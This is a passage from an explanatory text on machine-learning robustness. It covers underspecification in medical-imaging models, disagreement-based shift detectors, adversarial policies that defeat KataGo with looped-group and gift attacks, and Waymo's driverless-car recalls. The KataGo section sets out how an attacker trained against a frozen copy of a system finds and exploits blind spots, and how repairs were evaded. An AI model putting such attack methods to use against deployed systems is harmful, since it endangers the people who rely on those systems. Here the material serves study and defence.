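D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures caused by a structural mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. In a structural failure, the model learns the wrong cue because using it improves accuracy on the training data. This happened with the cows and camels, and a model retrained on the same photographs would make the same errors on pictures taken on a beach.

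Underspecification means that more than one cue fits the data equally well, as shape and location do in the pictures of stars and moons. Retrained models can then make different errors, depending on which cue each happened to learn.

The two causes need different repairs. If the wrong cue predicts the labels in the data better than the right one, making the model use the right cue will lower held-out accuracy (by five percentage points in the cow example), and anyone who then selects models by held-out score will undo the repair. Training more copies won't help, so the developer needs different data or a different training objective. If both cues predict the labels equally well, the developer can add a requirement without losing held-out accuracy, because some member of $F^*$ already meets it. Adding examples in which the cues conflict would also work, as in the equation.

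Retraining gives some indication of which problem a developer has, but it can mislead. In the experiments by Scimeca and colleagues, the networks could have used either colour or shape to fit the data, but they relied on colour in run after run. Retrained copies that all make the same mistakes therefore don't prove that the data favour the wrong cue.

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, describe a case in which the data do seem to be at fault. They trained networks to forecast the blood glucose of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, with a separate model for each person. Some researchers hope doctors could use such a model as a "digital twin" to try out insulin doses before treating the patient. Insulin lowers glucose, but people often take it when their glucose is already high or rising, so a model can learn from the records that insulin predicts high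 glucose.

The researchers changed the insulin dose in the input and checked which way the glucose forecast moved. A network given insulin data but no constraint on insulin's effect wrongly forecast higher glucose after more insulin. Penalising such errors during training corrected the problem. The results held in two separate groups of patients and across five random seeds, so a fault in the data is a more likely cause of the error than chance.

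Accuracy would have been a poor way to choose between these models. A simpler network without the added physiology made the best forecasts one step ahead. One and two hours ahead, every network was less accurate than a rule that repeats the last glucose reading, and that rule can't respond to insulin at all. However, Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the direction of the response, so passing their test wouldn't make a model safe for choosing a dose.

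### Picking one model from many

If a pipeline can return many good models, a developer could train several and keep the best. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works for medical images. The researchers used five kinds of image, including chest X-rays and blood cells, and four network designs. For each of the 20 combinations, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer.

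Only two of the 1,000 models could be distinguished in accuracy from the best in their group at the usual level of statistical significance. Models that did well on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did poorly on the test images. The model whose settings the researchers had tuned did not stand out from the others.

Part of the explanation is that some of the test sets were small. The breast ultrasound set had only 156 images, so for one design the comparison couldn't distinguish an error rate of 7% from one of 17%. The researchers also ran a more sensitive comparison, based on whether two models make errors on the same images, and found many more differences. On abdominal CT scans, only about 12% of the copies of one design were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. That figure probably exaggerates the differences, because the best of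 50 copies is likely to owe some of its score to luck, but calling all of these models "equally valid" seems too strong.

How often the copies disagreed is more worrying for patients. The share of images on which at least one copy gave a different answer ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Half of the ultrasound patients could therefore have got a different result if the developer had used another seed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports that models of similar accuracy gave conflicting answers on up to about half of cases.

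More accurate networks gave more stable answers. When Lockfisch and colleagues moved to a larger design, average accuracy on eye scans rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all copies of the network agreed rose by about ten percentage points. Where the larger design wasn't more accurate, overall stability hardly changed, though some of the patients who got unstable answers were different.

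Choosing the copy that does best on a stress test is more promising, but the advantage may not last. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten copies of a small network to read handwritten digits, with an average accuracy of 99.5%. They used software to try to prove that no change to an image, up to a set size, could alter a network's answer. For one size of change, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average. The standard deviation between copies was 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy.

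They then split the 100 images in half to see whether the same copies did well on both halves. The correlation between the halves was above 0.96 for digits, but as low as 0.31 for networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars. With only 50 images in each half, chance may have weakened the Mars correlation, but a developer who picked the best Mars network on one half would have had little reason to expect it to be the best on the other.

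Other researchers use different criteria to choose between accurate models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes searches for models that discriminate less between groups or make less arbitrary decisions. These searches generally can't cover the whole Rashomon set because it is too large to list. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) selects and combines models based on differences in the explanations for their answers. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses moving two models' predictions closer together where they disagree. This would help in lending, where a person refused a loan by one model can fairly ask why the bank didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved it.

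Chance differences between random seeds can also distort comparisons between rival systems. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* reports that when the task was to outline the tumour core in a collection of African brain scans, detectors that differed only in their seed varied as much as the two systems being compared. For the whole tumour, the gap between the systems was much larger than the effect of the seed.

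### Disagreement as a warning

Since the copies disagree mostly on particular cases, a hospital could run several and call a doctor when they disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten copies that answered only when unanimous. The groups' answers were more accurate than a single model's and, for most combinations of image and design, more consistent, but some patients got no answer. On some chest X-rays, all the copies made the same errors, so requiring unanimity did not catch them.

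There is a mathematical reason to expect disagreement to track errors. If a collection of independently trained models is well calibrated, then for two of its members $f$ and $f'$,

$$P\big(f(x) \ne f'(x)\big) \approx P\big(f(x) \ne y\big)$$

on average. The left side is the rate at which the two models disagree, and the right side is the error rate. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the correct answers $y$, which a hospital may not have until much later. But models that are calibrated on their training distribution may not be calibrated after a shift, when the estimate would be most useful.

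*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents an alarm called D3M based on this idea. Training many complete networks takes a lot of computation, so D3M uses one network and learns a range of plausible final layers for it. Before release, the developers take batches of held-out cases, draw many variants of the final layer for each batch, and record the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the main model. They repeat the calculation on batches of new cases during use. In the main tests, the alarm went off if a new batch's highest disagreement rate reached the top 10% of the recorded rates.

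The researchers tested D3M on three datasets in which a shift was known to have reduced accuracy. The table gives the share of batches that set off the alarm.

| Shift | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10 | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph-node slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

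The alarm works well on the slides, but the heart-disease results are too noisy to rely on, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs even for batches of 50. An older method called Detectron detected 82% of the heart-disease batches of that size and 83% of the CIFAR-10 ones. However, it needs further training, and it needs the original training data during use, which privacy rules may forbid.

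If D3M raised an alarm at every change in the data, people would soon ignore it. To check for this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. The model lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

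Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's variants tend to agree because they differ only in their final layer. If the rest of the network had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, the variants could all give the same wrong answer, and D3M would not raise an alarm.

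## A superhuman Go program beaten by a simple strategy

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, became much stronger than any human player by playing against itself, but this meant its usual opponent had the same blind spots. Researchers then trained a program that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo almost every time. It wins by setting up a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

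### Groups, captures and loops

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass a turn, and two passes in a row end the game. The player whose stones occupy and surround more of the board wins.

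A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Other groups are often in a race to fill each other's liberties first.

Sometimes a group's stones form a closed loop around an enemy group. Suppose a white loop surrounds a small black group, and other black stones surround the loop. White can usually make the loop safe by capturing the small group. If White plays elsewhere for too long, Black fills the loop's last liberties and captures all of it, which can decide the game. Human players have little trouble with this, since an amateur who sees the danger captures the inner group in time.

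### How KataGo learns

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to follow promising moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position, and updates its ratings of the moves that led there. One round of this process is called a visit, so a program playing at 4,096 visits completes 4,096 rounds before every move. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo can consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds.

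KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates of who will win match the results of the games. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network improves, which in turn improves the search.

Mathematicians have proved that some idealised versions of self-play lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit. The exploitability of a fixed strategy $\pi$ is

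$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v^*$$

Here $u(\sigma, \pi)$ is the average result that an opponent's strategy $\sigma$ gets against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the result if both sides play perfectly. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can calculate the maximum. But any opponent gives a lower bound on it, so researchers can look for weaknesses by training an opponent to raise that bound.

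### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent, using a method close to KataGo's own, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its losses. The attacking program could run positions through KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It began by playing randomly and would have lost nearly every game against the full system, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and then versions with more search.

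The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules it had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo with little or no search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

When they repeated the training against the protected version, the new attacker learned to draw KataGo into forming a large looped group and then capture the group. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five games with positions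 where KataGo failed to find the right move even after a billion visits. More search helps, but it depends on the network's estimates, which were badly wrong. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the loop.

The attacker beat KataGo even though it was not a stronger Go program overall. Amateurs beat the attacker, while KataGo beats professionals, so the attacker, KataGo and human players form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. A program trained with as much computing power as KataGo, and equally strong, would be expected to win only half its games against KataGo.

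Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacking program's game records. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the strategy against several more top programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt. The attacking program itself did less well against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably in part because it still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo.

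### Why years of strong play missed it

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because a program that finds one can use it to win and then learns to defend against it. But a large, vulnerable loop rarely forms when both sides play sensibly. Human players had little reason to try making one, since the attack involves poor moves and the attacker seems to be losing until the capture.

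The program's ratings couldn't have revealed the problem, because they measure which network is better at the kind of Go that KataGo networks play. The ratings on KataGo's public training page are based on about two million games between KataGo networks. A variety of networks are used to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but according to the page, the ratings may still be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. The ratings are similar to a held-out test, since the opponents come from the same source as the training games.

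Unlike the invisible patterns that image classifiers use, the loops that KataGo misjudged were easy for people to see.

### Three attempted repairs

In December 2022, KataGo's main developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a looped-group attack already under way. This is a form of adversarial training, which teaches a system to resist attacks by training it on them. Wu later added other looped positions, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The repair worked well against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

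In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether the repair would stop an attacker that could adapt. They trained the original attacker further against the repaired KataGo, which raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. This training took 8% of the compute used for the repair and changed the attacker's strategy only slightly.

They also found a new weakness that doesn't involve a loop. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules of Go forbid. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

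For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, which also used a loop and had never played the intermediate versions, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits.

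The third repair was to use a different kind of network. KataGo's was convolutional, so each layer combined information mostly from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it reaches top human strength at 32,768 visits. A retuned attacker won 78% of games against it when it used twice as many visits.

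The table gives the main results. The compute column counts all of an attacker's training, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from. The figure for the original attack is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute needed to train KataGo.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
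|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | Original | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned, with loops | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retuned, with loops | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
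| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Retuned, with loops | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. But the last attacker in the series won 59% of games against the same system at 4,096 visits, so a developer who had tested only the new attacker at that setting would have wrongly concluded that the nine rounds had worked.

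Some of the compute comparisons also make the attacks look less demanding than they were. The 5% figure measures the attacker's compute against a total that includes KataGo's original training. By the study's totals, the nine rounds of repair added about 6,600 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 chip), and the new attacker took 1,401, about a fifth as much. For the attack on the transformer, the retuning alone took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer, which had been trained for only a short time.

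Defending against a known attack takes much less compute than finding a new one. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. This difference could eventually favour defenders if they could collect enough different attacks, but an attacker needs to find only one that still works. The repair also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version trained for nine rounds, with both at 4,096 visits.

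### Why the network misjudges loops

Wu suggested that the convolutional design was at fault. Such a network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours and adding them up. This works for a group shaped like a chain or a tree. In a large loop, a total could travel all the way round, so the network would count the same liberties again, making the group look safer than it is. Large loops are rare, so training would do little to correct the error.

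Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the loop. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. Adversarial training had changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but it doesn't establish what those channels calculate or whether they count liberties.

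The transformer result is evidence that Wu's explanation is incomplete. The transformer misjudged looped groups even on 11-by-11 boards, where a loop can't be very large. The original attacker also won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against it. Design may still affect how serious the weakness is. Tseng and colleagues mention separate work in which a network combining both designs resisted looped positions better than a convolutional one, but not completely.

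They think self-play is a likelier cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and judgement may settle on a method that works in their games, and never meet the positions that would expose its faults. Other weaknesses fit this explanation. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu describes a rare Go problem that all modern programs failed and that self-play seemed unlikely to teach them. Wu trained KataGo specifically on that problem for a week. Earlier programs also misplayed a complicated opening called the flying dagger, which KataGo's developers corrected with hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues left those positions out when they trained the transformer, and the weakness returned, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

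But a lack of examples can't fully explain why KataGo mishandles loops. It played many games with loops during the nine rounds and still failed when the loop, or the group inside it, had a different size or shape. These variations are minor to a person and call for the same defence. The network seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of loop without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, but they didn't test either on Go.

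### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has kept improving. Its training page lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and by then volunteers had contributed about 95 million training games. By August 2026 the project had also released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that these make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes Shin as saying that humans can't beat AI in an even game. Shin lost the first game but won the next two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) calls this the first official series a human had won against KataGo under those conditions. Press accounts describe ordinary strong play, not a looped-group trick.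 By contrast, Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

Nobody seems to have published a test of looped-group attacks on the 2025 and 2026 networks. These networks may resist the attacks better, since adversarial training had continued for at least 17 months by the time of the last tested network and more search now takes less computation. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable, so the new design alone is not a reason to think the problem has gone away. Higher ratings are not a reason either, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attack worked best.

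### Trained attackers and ordinary use

The attacker played a huge number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo whose network it could consult freely, and almost nobody uses KataGo in this way. Someone who uses it to review a club game will probably never see a vulnerable loop, and three years of heavy public use without a known case suggest that the weakness hardly matters for that purpose.

The objection is much weaker when somebody wants the system to fail. Finding the strategy took a lot of compute, but a person can use it after studying some games, even against programs whose networks they have never had access to. The misjudgement also doesn't depend on who made the loop, so KataGo's analysis could be just as wrong if two ordinary players happened to produce the same position.

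The difference between ordinary use and attack is mostly how often the bad situation comes up. Say it arises in a share $q$ of uses, and the system fails at rate $e_1$ in that situation and $e_0$ otherwise. The overall failure rate is

$$q\,e_1 + (1-q)\,e_0$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, even failing every time in that situation adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the total, an increase that an ordinary test would probably miss. But an opponent who can create the situation at will raises $q$ towards 1.

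A system that reads X-rays has no opponent choosing its patients, so its failure rate in normal use can stay low even if it has a blind spot as bad as KataGo's. But $q$ can also rise by accident, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population, and a rare kind of input becomes common.

The case also doesn't show how many other systems have such blind spots. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to avoid the problem, since the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and defending against attacks needn't conflict with playing well. Their own nine-round system did get weaker at ordinary Go, so that conflict is harder to avoid in practice than in principle. Still, the case is strong evidence that a specialised system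 can be far better than people on average and worse than a beginner in a particular situation.

Developers of other systems could also train a program to search for failures, but the results would be harder to interpret. In Go, a real opponent could make any legal move, and the rules determine who won. A program that alters X-rays until a classifier fails may create images that no scanner would produce, and a doctor may have to decide whether the classifier's answer was wrong.

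## Driverless cars and situations first met on the road

A large fleet of driverless cars will run into the rare situations that the cars handle badly, so nobody has to train an attacker to find them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn. Over the next year or so, some of them drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes.

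Waymo reported each of these faults as a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In a recall, the manufacturer describes the defect and the planned fix to the regulator, and a software recall doesn't usually involve taking cars to a garage. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so it can send them new software or narrow their operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions in which they may drive.

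### School buses

State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) is extended, and to stay stopped while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a bus that was letting students off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove away down its other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. The regulator thought earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, given how many miles the cars were driving.

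Waymo's own monitoring had picked up an event on the same date, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too soon. In October, its engineers looked into why cars were passing school buses more often, and found a cause. Their explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), goes roughly like this:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for the bus.
2. Its software predicts what the vehicles around it intend to do. A release dated 20 August had changed the method for making these predictions.
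3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concludes that the car is in the way of the bus or another vehicle with priority.
4. An older feature, meant to stop the car from blocking such vehicles, makes it drive on.

That feature hadn't caused this behaviour before the August release. The 100 million miles were also driven before it, so they were no evidence of how the new predictions would work with the old feature.

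Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board reviewed the problem, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Schools also counted violations, with the help of cameras on their buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A letter from the Austin district, quoted by Government Technology, describes a car driving past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

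The district reported five violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions another on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the update yet, but every car had it by 1 December. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools when students were arriving and leaving. The company refused, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports, and said its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

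### The remote worker's answer

The best-documented violation after the update took place in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but doesn't regulate, used video to reconstruct it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 that morning, in clear weather and daylight, a westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane next to it.

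The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people at a distance give the car information or advice. While the car waited, another car passed the bus in the lane beside it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause or explained the worker's mistake. But the November repair was for cars that moved because their software registered them as blocking a bus, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened here. The car had stopped correctly and sent a query, apparently because its software couldn't reliably identify what the sensors had detected. It then moved because a worker more than a thousand miles away gave the wrong answer. The repair addressed a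 different cause of illegal passing and wouldn't have prevented this. The human check made the outcome worse, since the car would have stayed within the law if it had waited.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, which casts doubt on the assumption that ordinary drivers would have done better.

Two days later the Austin district reported another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route. On 23 January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded to the Austin reports by saying that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). This is probably true, and it helps explain how the fault got through testing. At 2,000 encounters a week, a four-month school term would contain about 34,000. Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six would be fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. At that rate, a test with 300 school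 buses would have about an 80% chance of finding nothing wrong, though the real rate was higher if other violations went unreported.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the update.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with the later incidents, which could have been concentrated in the winter. A citation also requires somebody to catch the violation, and the months since March include the summer holidays. But they also include parts of two school years, and the fleet was growing. The first repair clearly didn't stop the violations, but later changes may have.

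### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles and describes the defect as a tendency to slow for flooded lanes on faster roads without stopping.

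Waymo had no new software ready, so on the day of the incident it changed the cars' operating limits. It used weather-related controls and altered maps to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It called this an interim remedy and told the regulator that it was still developing the final one.

An operating limit like this leaves the fault in place. In the terms used for KataGo's looped groups, it reduces $q$, the share of trips on which the bad situation comes up, but not $e_1$, the chance of failing once it does. The limit therefore works only as well as people can predict where the situation will arise, and flash floods are hard to predict.

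The limits weren't enough. In May, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes this to extreme weather and further trouble with cars driving into flooded areas. Suspending service in a city is a much cruder limit, but it doesn't require knowing which streets will flood.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking paying passengers on freeways in 2025, after carrying employees and guests on them for more than a year. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that the company tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads. The cars still repeatedly drove into construction zones, which are a normal part of freeway driving and can hardly have been unexpected in themselves.

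The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The counts in the other rows come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and further details come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
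|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Paused freeway rides, issued a recall in June and updated the software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles | Narrowed the operating limits on 6 November |
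| 9 November | 3 | Entered construction areas marked with cones | Added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

None of these incidents caused a collision or injury, but they could be frightening. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS that the car sped up through a construction zone, past signs and lights, while police chased it. He remembered thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo" (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

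The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo added better information about planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. The repair therefore depended partly on the kind of remote help that had gone wrong in Austin.

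Freeway rides resumed on 25 June. The next incidents Waymo reported began on 1 October, so the repair may have worked for a while, or the cars may have met fewer closures they couldn't handle.

The closure looked slightly different each time. In Phoenix the cars missed signs on ramps. A month later, in California, they entered from the next lane through gaps in a row of cones. A person would understand from either that the lane was shut. Repairs to KataGo failed in a similar way, as the program learned to defend some looped groups but not others of a different size or shape. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether its cars made the same underlying mistake each time.

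Early in November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and stressed that the latest incidents had come after an earlier restriction and after repairs, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before its driverless cars can return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations. Until then, it can keep testing there with a specialist behind the wheel.

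Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, and on 19 November it filed a second recall for closed lanes (26E086). The recall covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It has no final remedy, and the interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

The November restrictions show how two kinds of operating limit compare. On 6 November, Waymo tried to keep its cars away from places where they might encounter a closed lane, but three days later three cars entered closed lanes. A ban on all freeways is much easier to enforce, because a car's map shows which roads are freeways and nobody has to predict where lanes will be closed. However, passengers then lose all freeway trips because of problems in a few places.

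### A police officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day for a fault that had caused a collision in May. A police officer was directing traffic by hand at an intersection. The Waymo car recognised the signal to stop, and stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction.

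Waymo found that its software didn't always keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. A test of whether the system could identify police officers' signals in pictures would have missed this fault, because the car had read the signal correctly. A human driver would probably remember being told to wait. According to Tiền Phong, the company finished updating its cars on 6 November and knows of no other collision linked to the fault.

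### What the filings disclose about causes

Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the regulator's forms for the school-bus, flood and June freeway recalls, so most of what the public knows comes from the company's short descriptions of the defects.

A driverless car has to detect what is around it, predict what other road users will do, and choose an action, and the reported faults involve different parts of that job. In the school-bus case, the fault began with prediction. At the flooded road, detection worked but the choice of action was wrong. Waymo reports that its cars in construction zones failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It doesn't say how many incidents each explanation accounts for.

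None of this establishes whether the fault lay in a learned cue, like those researchers found in X-ray classifiers, or in a rule that an engineer wrote. A network might, for example, have learned to recognise a closed lane by an arrangement of signs and cones that most construction crews use, and then failed when a crew set them out differently, though there is no public evidence of this. DeGrave and colleagues could swap the markers on an X-ray and watch the output change because they had the networks in front of them, but outsiders can't run such tests on Waymo's software.

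In the cases described, the cars often had to balance one sensible aim against another. A car that stays still may block a bus, and one that avoids a hazard on the freeway may have to leave its lane. Waymo does not explain why its car slowed for the flood without stopping, but stopping suddenly on a fast road can also be dangerous.

Telling a driverless car to stop whenever it is unsure, the obvious fix, can block traffic. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* reports that Waymo's cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025. The feature that sent cars past school buses was meant to prevent such obstructions.

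### Safer on average

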